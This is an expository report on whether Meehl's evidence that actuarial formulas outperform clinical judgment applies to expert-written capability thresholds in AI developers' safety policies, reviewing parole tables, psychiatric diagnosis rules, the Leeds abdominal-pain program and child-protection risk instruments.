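# Data-derived actuarial rules and expert-written thresholds in AI safety policies

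## What did Meehl's evidence show, and about which kind of rule?

Psychologists have long studied whether clinical or actuarial prediction is right more often. An expert makes a clinical prediction by weighing the facts about a person in his head, while an actuarial prediction comes from putting the same facts through a fixed formula. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the first comparisons in 1954 and found that the formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one. More than a hundred later studies have mostly supported his finding.

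Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety policies that also contain rules fixed in advance. These policies describe levels of AI ability, such as being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Meehl's result is a reason to trust these rules over the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time only if they are the kind of rule that he and his successors tested.

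### A parole table and a sentence in a policy

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955) describes his method in *Parole Prediction*. Burgess sorted the men by 21 items in their records, such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality, and calculated the parole violation rate for each subgroup. A man received one point for each of his subgroups that had violated less often than the men as a whole. Burgess then counted the violators at each level of the total score. The table he printed covers 1,000 men, of whom somewhat more than a quarter violated. Among the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5 percent violated, compared with 76 percent of the 25 men with two to four points. A parole board could count a new candidate's points and look up the violation rate for his score.

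The other rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on preparing for model abilities that could lead to severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, reproduces the wording. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model at that level calls for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had first published the framework in December 2023, "well before models approached" capabilities of this order. Nobody then had records of 3,000 novices showing which of them had built a weapon with a model's help, so the rule had to come from people thinking about what might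 happen.

The two rules look alike because both were written down before anyone applied them to a new case. They differ in where their content came from, and keeping that difference clear requires a few fixed terms.

*Clinical judgment* means making a prediction by combining the available information in one's head. The term comes from the clinic, but it applies equally to a psychiatrist, a loan officer or an AI safety researcher who predicts this way. A *mechanical rule* is a procedure, fixed in advance, that gives the same output for the same inputs, whatever its origin. An *actuarial rule* is a mechanical rule whose content comes from observed relations between inputs and known outcomes. Life insurers' mortality tables are the standard example. An *expert-written rule* is one whose items, weights or cut-offs experts chose without fitting them to outcomes. A *capability threshold* is a described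 level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl drew the crucial line in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, an article they published in *Science* in 1989. On their account an interpretation is truly actuarial only if it meets two conditions. It must be automatic, which leaves no room for discretion at the moment of use, and it must rest on empirically established relations between the data and the event of interest. They were careful to say that a computer does not by itself satisfy the second condition. Suppose a clinician writes down what he believes various test scores mean, and a programmer turns his notes into software that prints an interpretation for every patient. The printout is perfectly automatic. It is still not actuarial, because the program contains the clinician's opinions and nobody has established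 that they are true. (A formula fitted to an expert's own past decisions has a similar standing, since it learns from his opinions and not from outcomes.)

The two conditions can come apart in either direction, so there are four possibilities:

| | Applied automatically | Applied by judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted to outcomes** | A clerk enters a student's school rank and test score into an equation fitted to an earlier class and records the predicted grade | A parole board reads the violation rate for a prisoner's score, then decides as it sees fit |
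| **Expert-written** | Researchers choose weights for 30 items in a patient's history and add them up to get a prognosis | A psychiatrist applies a committee's diagnostic criteria, which ask whether the patient's distress is "clinically significant" |

Everything in the left-hand column is mechanical, but only the top left cell is actuarial. OpenAI's sentence belongs in the bottom row, and which column it falls in depends on how the company applies it.

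Burgess's table, the founding example, is surprisingly hard to classify as actuarial or expert-written. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe his 21 factors as ones that expert opinion considered favorable or unfavorable. If so, the first formula to beat the clinicians was an expert-written checklist with equal weights. Schuessler says the points came from observed violation rates, which would make the table actuarial. Schuessler is probably right, because Burgess labeled the score column as a count of factors "above the average," and an average comes from data. But Meehl himself described the study the other way and didn't seem to think the difference mattered much, which is a first sign that the literature did not classify rules by their origin.

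### What the comparisons found

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, has one chapter of empirical comparisons, which Pollock quotes at length in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about equal to the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl report that the statistics in the one exception were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

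Theodore Sarbin's study, a typical comparison, tested predictions of first-quarter grades for 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation that Sarbin had taken from an earlier sample. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, made their own predictions. They had the same two numbers, along with an interviewer's notes, a vocational interest inventory, a personality inventory, further test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, and their own interview with the student. For the 89 women, the counselors' predictions correlated .69 with actual grades and the clerk's .70. For the 73 men, the figures were .35 and .45. In 1954 Meehl found no significant difference between the two methods, but four decades later Grove and Meehl called the gap for the men significant. The earlier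 reading seems safer with so few students, but even a tie would mean that the counselors' training and additional information did not make their predictions more accurate than the equation's.

Burgess's parole study also compared his points score with predictions by prison psychiatrists. For the two psychiatrists Meehl quotes, predictions of success were correct 85 and 80 percent of the time, slightly better than the score's 76 percent. Their predictions of failure were correct 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the score. The psychiatrists had the advantage of setting aside an unknown number of men as doubtful, while the score had to cover everyone. The score had an advantage too, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose records he had used to derive the points. Meehl called the result "postdiction" for this reason.

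Meehl noted that nearly all the studies in his collection concerned success in some kind of training, relapse into crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he did not think they yet supported a general law. He also noted that only seven of the studies with several variables used weights fitted by an efficient statistical method. In the other eight, the researchers assigned the weights "judgmentally or by other non-optimal methods." Meehl counted this in the formulas' favor, since they had matched or beaten clinical judgment even though many of them did not use the best weights. His 1954 conclusion therefore rests on formulas with non-optimal weights as well as fitted ones.

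The same holds for the much larger review that William Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. Grove and Meehl had described its design and main results in 1996. The reviewers looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation, military training and corporate bankruptcy. For each study they took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods. They called a result decisive only if that difference was at least about as large as the gap between getting 50 and 60 percent of predictions right.

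By that standard, 64 studies (47 percent) favored the mechanical method, 64 were ties, and 8 (6 percent) favored the clinicians. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10 percent more accurate, according to the 2000 paper. The eight studies that favored the clinicians had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed the reviewers, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they did against the formula.

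In about half of the studies in this tally, the expert did as well as the formula, within the margin the reviewers had set, so the result was less one-sided than readers often remember. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count for the formula because it usually costs less to run. They also note that in a majority of the studies the clinician had all of the formula's information and more. The second argument seems stronger, since it bears on accuracy rather than cost.

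The review of these 136 studies counted a scheme as "mechanical" if someone else could reproduce its output exactly. This included optimized formulas such as multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit past outcomes, as well as unweighted sums of predictors, actuarial tables, and computer programs. It also included rules that cut a single variable at a fixed point, "perhaps arbitrarily chosen," so a rule that experts had made up could qualify. In this report's terms, the review compared clinical judgment with mechanical rules, only some of which were actuarial.

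The literature these authors rely on includes at least one clear case of an expert-written rule. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman tried to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale had 30 items, from the duration of the psychosis to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. She weighted the items by judgment, according to how often earlier researchers had mentioned them and how important they had thought them, rather than fitting the weights to her patients. The psychiatric staff made a prognosis for each patient at a conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl break the results down by how the patients turned out. Among the 139 who did not improve, the largest group, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 85 percent and the psychiatrists for 49 percent. For the 56 patients whose illness went into remission,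 the figures were 90 and 52 percent. The scale's lead was widest among patients who were much improved, at 86 percent against 41, and narrowest among the few who improved only slightly, at 46 against 34.

Over all 343 patients, this works out at about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the psychiatrists. The gap is very large for this literature, even though the rule's weights were set by opinion. Staff judged the outcomes in meetings and may have remembered what they had predicted, but that would have helped the psychiatrists.

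So Meehl's evidence does include expert-written rules, but two things limit what we can conclude from Wittman's success. She based her weights partly on earlier studies of similar patients, so the scale indirectly drew on outcome data. And we know the scale worked only because she then treated 343 people and checked the results. Every expert-written rule in Meehl's literature, including the crude one-variable cut-offs, was tested after it was written.

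The way a rule was derived also mattered. Grove and Meehl report that weighted linear formulas such as regression gave the best results, and that simple unweighted sums did not seem to work as well. A 2006 meta-analysis of mental-health practitioners, covering 67 studies from 56 years of research, likewise found that the advantage of statistical methods varied with the type of formula, as well as with the kind of prediction, the setting, and the amount of information the clinician had. In its most stringent sample, of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians, which is close to the figure reported in 2000 for a much wider range of professions.

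The most serious exceptions come from medicine. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss a study of intensive care in which a physician predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for acutely ill patients. The physician had taken the history, examined the patient and read the laboratory results and X-rays, so he had information that the score did not include. A later version of the system was better than physicians at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital. This fits Dawes, Faust and Meehl's view that the physician's advantage came from his information and not from how he combined it, although one revised system does not prove this for medicine in general.

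*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined rules that researchers had derived statistically from patients with known diagnoses. It attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who sends nearly everyone for further tests will miss fewer diagnoses but raise more false alarms than a rule with a stricter cut-off, even if the two are equally good at telling the sick from the well. Some of the wins and losses in a tally of correct predictions could therefore reflect a different balance of errors rather than a difference in skill.

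### Goldberg's rule and Einhorn's pathologists

The averages reveal little about how a formula beats a trained person. Two studies show this more clearly, and the 1989 article in *Science* relies on both.

Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, worked on a distinction that mattered in psychiatric hospitals at the time, between patients with a neurosis and patients with a psychosis. Psychologists tried to make it from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that yields scores on a set of scales. Goldberg took scores on 11 scales, together with the diagnoses that psychiatrists had given on discharge, and searched statistically for the combination that best separated the two groups. The most effective one was absurdly simple. Add three of the scales and subtract two others:

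$$G = (L + Pa + Sc) - (Hy + Pt)$$

*L* is meant to detect people who present themselves too favorably, and the other four scales are named after old diagnostic categories (paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria, psychasthenia). The rule classifies a patient as neurotic if *G* is below 45 and as psychotic otherwise. If a patient scores 50, 60 and 65 on the three added scales and 70 and 75 on the two subtracted ones, *G* is 175 − 145 = 30, so the rule classifies the patient as neurotic. The rule does not use the other six scales, the shape of the profile, or the subtle patterns that clinicians learned to look for.

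Goldberg then collected 861 new profiles from seven hospitals and clinics in California, Minnesota and Ohio and gave them to 29 judges. Some had hardly used the test, and others were psychologists with doctorates and long experience of it. Over all the cases, the average judge was right 62 percent of the time, the best judge 67 percent, and the rule 70 percent. The rule did about as well as the judges in three of the seven settings, and its lead came from the other four.

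The rule beat the best judge by only three percentage points, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl were impressed by how little anyone could do to close the gap. In a follow-up, the judges practiced on 300 more profiles with the correct diagnosis printed on the back, making about 4,000 judgments over repeated sessions, and none of them reached 70 percent on the test cases. Some judges then received the rule's answer for every profile, were told how accurate the rule was, and could choose whether to use it. They improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

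That last result belongs in the top right cell of the table above, for fitted rules that people apply by judgment, as do two others. Pollock takes from Meehl's book a study of 543 college freshmen, in which counselors who knew the equation's prediction and adjusted it tended to be less accurate than the equation, though the difference was of borderline significance. Dawes and colleagues add an experiment in which researchers told baseball fans that in 70 percent of past seasons the most valuable player had come from the team higher in the standings. Fans who knew the game well did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they set the rule aside more often. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tried this arrangement in only a few settings.

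The "correct" diagnosis in Goldberg's study was a psychiatrist's discharge diagnosis, so the outcome was itself an expert's opinion, though one based on far more information than a questionnaire. The rule predicted what hospital psychiatrists would conclude. Even perfect accuracy at this would not establish how close their diagnoses were to the patients' real conditions.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study avoids that problem because its outcome was death. He used biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was untreatable at the time. Pathologists rated each slide on nine features that they themselves considered relevant to severity, then gave an overall severity rating. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Einhorn then fitted a formula that used the pathologists' nine ratings as inputs. When he checked it against actual survival, he found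 a modest but statistically significant relation.

Here the experts supplied every input, because only a pathologist can read a slide. They knew what to look at, and they saw it accurately enough for their ratings to carry information about survival, but they could not combine the nine ratings. Meehl's book contains an earlier case of the same problem. Skilled readers of social casework files rated factors from a client's first interview, and even a crude index of those ratings correlated .52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another.

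An expert-written rule relies on experts to choose what to measure, which they do well, but also to set the weights. In Einhorn's study the weights came from outcomes, whereas in an expert-written rule they come from the same kind of judgment that failed when the pathologists formed an overall rating. Wittman's scale shows that weights chosen by judgment can still work well, at least when there are 30 of them and past research to go on. Neither study had pathologists or psychiatrists write a rule from nothing for an event that they had never observed.

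### What every one of these studies needed

A comparison of this kind makes demands on the world as well as on the researcher. It requires a large number of cases that resemble one another, and for each of them a record of whether the predicted event took place. It also requires a second batch of cases, which played no part in making the rule. (A prediction can do without a tally of past cases if it follows from a well-tested theory, as the prediction of an eclipse does, but none of the formulas in this literature had such a theory behind it.)

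Goldberg's rule shows why the cases have to be similar. The questionnaire is scored so that the general population averages 50 on each scale. A person who is average on every scale therefore gets 150 − 100 = 50, which is over the cut-off, and the rule classifies him as psychotic. The rule isn't defective, but Goldberg fitted it to psychiatric patients who had one of two diagnoses. Its output means nothing for anyone else, and nothing in the formula shows when it is being applied outside that population.

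Fresh cases matter because a search through enough variables will always turn up some that happen to fit the past. The casework index correlated .62 with progress in the sample it was derived from, and its fall to .52 in a new sample is to be expected. Dawes and colleagues list three ways researchers have guarded against this problem: testing the rule on a new sample, using a sample so large that chance hardly matters, or giving every item the same weight so that there is nothing to overfit. A rule with no fitted weights cannot reflect accidents in the data. An expert-written rule has the same protection, but only because it takes nothing from the data at all.

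Meehl's other ground rule was that the clinician and the formula should work from exactly the same information. Researchers have often broken it, nearly always in the clinician's favor. In most of the studies in Grove's review, the clinician had all of the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than he did. Dawes and colleagues point out that the result is unambiguous if the clinician loses despite his extra information, but if he wins, he may have combined the facts better or just had better facts, and a formula with the same facts might have won too. The clinician's 64 defeats in the tally are therefore more informative than his eight victories.

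A later study covered 1,035 prisoners whom the Pennsylvania parole authorities interviewed between October 1977 and May 1978. The board reached a final decision in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers also rated each man's prospects under supervision, his risk of future crime, his risk of dangerous crime and his potential for assault. A year later about a quarter of the parolees had failed in some way, and none of the ratings had predicted any of the outcomes, with the largest correlation being .06. A formula using three items from the files the interviewers had read (type of offense, number of convictions, and violations of prison rules in the last year) reached a correlation of .22.

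A formula can beat clinical judgment and still have only modest predictive power, as the correlation of .22 shows. Schuessler cites a check of 22 published parole tables, in which using the table instead of making the same prediction for everyone reduced errors by an average of 16 percent. In some fields, both the formula and clinical judgment predict poorly, even though the formula does better.

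Actuarial rules also go out of date. One researcher built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released up to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 men released in the following six months. Violation rates had moved in regular steps with the score in the first group, but the pattern in the second was erratic and may have been due to chance. Similarly, Illinois adopted a table in 1938 based on parolees from 1925 to 1935, and men released later violated less often than it predicted at every level of the score. Schuessler attributes this to major social changes that made it easier or harder to stay out of trouble.

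The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin found a way to correct the Illinois table each year. Parole there lasted five years, and a fairly constant share of violations occurred in the first year, so he could estimate each group's five-year total from its first-year record. With this correction, the predicted rates came reasonably close to the actual ones. The method requires a new group of parolees to finish their first year every year, and someone to count how many violated parole.

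## How accurate are rules that experts write without outcome data?

Meehl's literature mostly compared people with formulas. To measure how much a formula's accuracy depends on outcome data, a researcher has to run the same rule twice on the same cases, once with numbers from past outcomes and once with numbers from experts. A research group in Leeds did this in 1972 with a computer program that diagnosed abdominal pain.

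### One program with two sets of numbers

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the Leeds work, Hasman (1999) explains why Tim de Dombal and his colleagues chose to study sudden abdominal pain. It is common, only a few diseases usually cause it, and doctors diagnose it mainly from symptoms and physical signs. Surgeons usually discover the cause when they operate, so the researchers could check their program's diagnoses. The program calculated the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including "nonspecific" pain, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

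The calculation needs two kinds of number. The first is the base rate of each disease among patients who arrive with this complaint. The second is the proportion of patients with each disease who show a given finding, such as tenderness on one side. The program multiplies the base rate of a disease by the proportions for all the findings that the doctor has recorded. It then does the same for the other diseases and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. In the simplest version, which assumes that the findings are independent of one another among patients with the same disease, the probability of disease $D_i$ given findings $s_1$ to $s_n$ is

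$$P(D_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)=\frac{P(D_i)\,P(s_1\mid D_i)\cdots P(s_n\mid D_i)}{\sum_k P(D_k)\,P(s_1\mid D_k)\cdots P(s_n\mid D_k)}$$

In an invented example with only two diagnoses, 30 percent of patients have appendicitis and 70 percent have nonspecific pain. One patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which happens in 70 percent of appendicitis cases and 20 percent of nonspecific pain cases. The muscles there are also tense, which happens in 60 percent of appendicitis cases and 20 percent of nonspecific pain cases. Multiplying each diagnosis's share of patients by the rates of the two findings gives 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.126 for appendicitis and 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.028 for nonspecific pain. The probability of appendicitis is 0.126 divided by the sum of the two products, 0.154, or 82 percent.

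Now suppose a doctor estimates the percentages from memory and thinks each sign occurs in 40 percent of patients with nonspecific pain. The second product rises to 0.112, and the probability of appendicitis drops to 53 percent. Neither error seems enormous alone, but the rule multiplies them together.

A program that covers seven diseases and, say, 30 findings needs 210 of these percentages as well as the seven base rates. Collecting them from patients takes a long time. According to Hasman, several researchers at the time wanted to ask doctors for the numbers instead, which would have made large surveys unnecessary.

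Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, had a computer program analyze each of 472 patients twice, once using data from 600 earlier patients and once using probabilities that six clinicians had estimated. The program was more accurate than the unaided doctors when it used the patient data, but often less accurate when it used the estimates, especially on the less common disorders. Hasman describes this fall in performance as significant, and the conclusion at the time was that nothing could yet replace large surveys of real patients.

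This is the cleanest evidence on the question because the two versions used the same patients, recorded findings and arithmetic, and differed only in where the probabilities came from. Both were mechanical rules, yet one did worse than the clinical judgment it was supposed to improve on. So a rule that is fixed in advance and gives the same answer every time won't necessarily match the experts.

A program that uses doctors' probability estimates can do worse than the doctors themselves, because diagnosing a disease and estimating how often a symptom occurs are separate skills, and few people have any reason to practice the second. A doctor can recognize appendicitis without knowing what share of patients with some other condition have tense muscles. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) quotes the Leeds researchers' own explanation, that clinicians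 "often have little idea of what 'true' probabilities are."

The weakness on less common disorders fits this explanation. A disease that accounts for 2 percent of cases would appear only about 12 times among 600 patients, so even the survey's figures for it would be rough. A clinician's impression of the disease is based on the cases he happens to have seen and remembered.

Other studies have measured doctors' probability estimates directly. Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986) gave 104 clinicians seven written case summaries and asked how likely a diagnosis was before any further test. Even on the case with the least disagreement, the answers ran from 2 to 82 percent, and on four of the seven the lowest and highest answers were more than 90 percentage points apart. The average standard deviation of 19.5 points is a better guide to the typical spread, because the extremes come from individual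 clinicians. Still, under Bayes' rule, different starting estimates lead to different final ones. If a test result is five times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, a clinician who starts from 2 percent should end at about 9 percent, and one who starts from 82 percent should end at about 96. *Generating pre-test probabilities*, a review of the problem for practicing doctors, reports that studies of such estimates have generally found poor accuracy.

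The version that used patient data also did well in other studies. In an earlier trial of 304 patients, *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) found that the program diagnosed 91.8 percent correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor to see each case. Hasman also describes a later study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals, in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose from 45 to 65 percent with the system's help. Part of that gain may have come from the program's structured form, since doctors in Leeds improved just by filling it in.

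Outcome data from one group of patients made the program accurate but also limited it to similar settings. Family doctors send different kinds of patients to different hospitals, so base rates differ. Hasman adds that doctors elsewhere interpreted some of the terms differently, which could make the program dangerous until they were trained. Attempts to extend it beyond acute abdominal pain, for instance to gynecological disorders, failed.

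Two later medical projects support the result of Leaper's trial, though less directly. Both used belief functions, a relative of probability theory in which a piece of evidence can support a group of diagnoses without dividing the support among them. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* reports that a diagnostic system worked better with past data, after the researchers had removed some overlapping measurements, than with expert opinion alone. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence* (2013) examines the earlier step of choosing variables. Variables the researchers chose on expert advice generally did worse than those they chose with statistical tests.

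That last finding complicates the lesson of Einhorn's pathologists, who chose nine useful features but could not combine them. Experts may know many of the things worth measuring but still include some that add nothing or leave out others that would have helped. In the same experiments, a group of doctors estimated that the pathologist named the single correct disease only 15 to 20 percent of the time, so experts already had a lot of trouble in this field.

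### Consensus and actuarial instruments in child protection

Child protection agencies have tried both kinds of rule on a much larger scale. Their caseworkers must judge which families are likely to abuse or neglect a child again, and many agencies give them a written instrument to help.

A *consensus instrument* is a list of warning signs that a panel of experts has agreed on. The caseworker rates the family on each sign and then judges the overall risk. An *actuarial instrument* uses a scoring sheet fitted to past cases to convert the caseworker's answers into a risk level.

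Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, compared two consensus systems with one actuarial system on 1,400 cases from four American states. Case-file readers used each system to classify families as low, medium or high risk, and the researchers checked for new investigations and confirmed maltreatment over the following 18 months. They judged each system by how much later maltreatment rates differed between its three risk groups, because a system that puts dangerous and safe families in the same group is of little use. The actuarial system separated the groups substantially better than either consensus system.

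*The Reliability and Predictive Validity of Consensus-Based Risk Assessment* (Barber, Trocmé and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1997 American study by Wood that shows good separation between risk groups. In that study, 34 percent of the abuse cases classified as high or very high risk led to a new confirmed report, compared with 5 percent of the low-risk cases. For neglect, the figures were 19 and 1 percent. Most families in the highest group still had no new confirmed report, so the instrument was better at sorting families into groups than at predicting what any one of them would do.

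The largest body of evidence is *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017), a meta-analysis of 30 studies that covered 27 instruments and 87,329 cases. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that an instrument gives a higher score to a random family in which maltreatment follows than to a random family in which it does not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The overall AUC was 0.681, which the researchers call moderate. Actuarial instruments did better than clinical ones, and instruments of all kinds predicted a first occurrence of maltreatment better than a repeat.

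These comparisons are less informative about expert-written rules than they first appear. The Ontario study by Barber and colleagues, which examined each part of a consensus instrument separately, shows why.

In 1998 Ontario introduced a risk assessment tool for all 53 of its children's aid societies. It had modified a tool from New York State without retesting it. A panel of experts had drawn up the items from theory, research and field experience. Caseworkers rated 22 of the items on a scale from 0 to 4, including the parent's alcohol or drug use, the child's behavior and the family's living conditions. Guided by a series of questions and prompts, they then chose an overall rating from 1 to 5 by judgment, not by adding up the item ratings.

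Barber and colleagues first checked whether different people would give a family the same ratings. Three current or former child protection workers read 132 case files independently. Pairs of readers agreed on the overall rating 47 percent of the time on average. Their average kappa was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's minimum for "fair" agreement was 0.3, which the readers reached on only nine of the 22 items.

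Hasman recounts that the Leeds group, before building its program, checked every candidate item for differences between observers. The group left out items that doctors interpreted in very different ways and defined the rest precisely. An expert can write a sensible item that two colleagues will score differently, and someone has to test it with both of them to find out.

Barber and colleagues then followed 1,118 families whose cases had closed, of whom about a quarter had confirmed maltreatment again. They found no statistically significant relation between the overall rating and later maltreatment. This is weak evidence against the rating, partly because the published figures conflict. For families first rated 4 or 5, the hazard ratio (the rate of new maltreatment relative to families rated 1) is 1.42 in the text but 2.25 in the accompanying table. The table's confidence interval runs from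 0.83 to 6.14, so the true rate could be anywhere from slightly lower than that of families rated 1 to about six times as high. The study therefore leaves open whether the overall rating works, which is a serious matter for a tool in use across a province.

The results for changes in the rating are harder to explain away. Caseworkers rated each family again when they closed the case, and recorded an improvement in 83 percent of cases. Maltreatment recurred in 25.5 percent of families with no improvement, 25.1 percent of those that improved by one level, 26.7 percent of those that improved by two, and 22.4 percent of those that improved by three or more. Barber and colleagues suggest that some workers may have decided to close the case first and then chosen a rating to match. The families had also received services in the meantime, and the study excluded children who were still in care, so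 we can't tell from these cases how the tool would have performed on everyone who entered the system.

Some of the experts' items did predict maltreatment. At the first assessment, each point for problems in the child's behavior went with a 12 percent higher rate of recurrence, and each point for the caregiver's past abuse or neglect with a 13 percent higher rate. A family with the maximum score on both items would therefore have about 2.6 times the rate of a family with zero on both. The effects might shrink in a new sample, since the researchers tested all 22 items on the same families. But the same two items also predicted recurrence when workers scored them at the end of the case.

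The caseworkers' overall ratings hardly reflected one of these two items, the child's behavior, which had a correlation of only .07 with them. The caregiver's past abuse or neglect had a correlation of .29. Experts had put useful items on the list, but the caseworkers' ratings correlated most strongly (.44) with the caregiver's motivation, which had no clear relation to later maltreatment. Barber and colleagues concluded that if any part of the tool should be dropped, it was the overall rating.

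Experts wrote the Ontario tool, but it was not mechanical. Experts also wrote the consensus systems that Baird and Wagner studied, and workers using them exercised their own judgment after rating the items. When one of these systems predicts less accurately than an actuarial instrument, the cause could be the experts' choice of items or the way the worker combined them.

| | Who or what chose the items | Who or what set the weights | Who or what combined them |
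|---|---|---|---|
| **Leeds program, patient data** | The Leeds group, after checking how doctors read each item | Records of 600 patients | Bayes' rule |
| **Leeds program, estimates** | The same group | Six clinicians | Bayes' rule |
| **Actuarial instrument** | Analysis of past cases | Analysis of past cases | A fixed scoring sheet |
| **Consensus instrument** | A panel of experts | Each caseworker, case by case | The caseworker's judgment |

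Leaper's two versions differ only in their weights, whereas the two child protection instruments differ in every column. A fairer test of the Ontario panel's work would add up the 22 ratings and check whether the total predicted maltreatment, but Barber and colleagues did not report one. A New York review of the instrument from which Ontario's descends came closer to such a test. Researchers coded possible predictors from old case files, including items from the consensus instrument, and found that a small number of them, with suitable weights, did better than the instrument in use. According to Barber and colleagues, however, the New York report left out important details such as the sample size.

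Actuarial instruments still require some judgment, because a caseworker has to answer the questions on the scoring sheet. In *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001) found that raters differed over families' risk levels under all three systems they examined, although agreement was significantly better under the actuarial one. Actuarial instruments aren't always more consistent, however. Barber and colleagues cite a consensus instrument in New Jersey with reliability coefficients between .85 and .90, and an actuarial instrument with a median kappa of only .66. Careful wording and training can apparently make either kind more consistent.

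### When experts' numbers were good enough

Wittman's scale for schizophrenia patients showed that an expert-written rule can do very well. Work on congenital heart disease in babies is a second favorable case. It contrasts with Leeds, although the experts had to supply probabilities in both.

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) describes a pilot study that compared experts' probability assessments with observations of real cases. The assessments were generally reliable but tended to be too extreme. For example, an expert might say that 95 percent of babies with a certain defect show a particular sign when only 85 percent do. The observations were collected by telephone, which the researchers thought might have added variation that made the experts look overconfident. They planned to check the assessments against data from the specialist hospital.

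They attribute the contrast with Leaper's result to the fact that doctors had studied the presentation of congenital heart disease in babies much more carefully than they had studied acute abdominal pain. If that is right, the experts were partly reporting what earlier doctors had observed and recorded, much as Wittman took her weights from earlier research. The explanation is plausible, but the two projects also measured different things. The heart study notes that Leaper and colleagues compared only the accuracy of the final diagnoses and did not identify which kinds of errors the clinicians had made in their estimates.

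The heart researchers proposed to revise the experts' probabilities after each new case, using each baby's case first to test the current figures and then to improve them. One simple way is to treat an expert's estimate as data from a small number of imaginary patients. Suppose an expert says 80 percent of patients show a sign, and the researchers count this as eight out of ten. If only ten of the next 20 real patients show the sign, the new figure is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. After a few hundred patients, the original estimate hardly matters. An expert-written rule can become actuarial in this way, as long as new cases keep coming and someone records how they turn out.

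A rule can also tolerate some kinds of error. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) describes experiments with three belief networks for disorders of the liver and bile ducts. A belief network is a diagram of the probabilistic links between diseases and findings. The researchers added random errors to the experts' probabilities and measured the average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis across many test cases. The errors had little effect on that average.

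Errors in an expert's estimates can cancel if they go in opposite directions, as the example of the two abdominal signs shows. The doctor overestimated how common both signs are in patients with nonspecific pain, and the errors accumulated, lowering his calculated probability of appendicitis from 82 to 53 percent. If he had put one sign at 40 percent and the other at 10, the product would have been 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.028, the same as with the true figures, and his answer would still have been 82 percent.

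The belief network experiments therefore don't contradict Leaper's trial. They tested the effect of adding random errors to the experts' figures, so we can learn little from them about the effect of systematic errors. One result from the belief function experiments is also consistent with a system tolerating a good deal of error in its values. The experts' values differed considerably from those in the data, but when the researchers put some of the experts' values into the system, its success at naming the right group of diseases fell slightly in one version and rose in another.

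### What the successful rules had in common

Wittman's points scale required much less expert knowledge than Leaper's table of percentages. To write a points scale, an expert needs to know whether each item makes recovery more or less likely and roughly how important it is. To fill in a table for Bayes' rule, the expert needs a percentage for every combination of disease and finding, so knowing that tense muscles are more common in appendicitis isn't enough. Past research is also more likely to have settled the direction of an effect than its size, and doctors may know without counting cases that a long illness is a worse sign than a short one. The next section explains why crude weights often work about as well as fitted ones when the directions are right.

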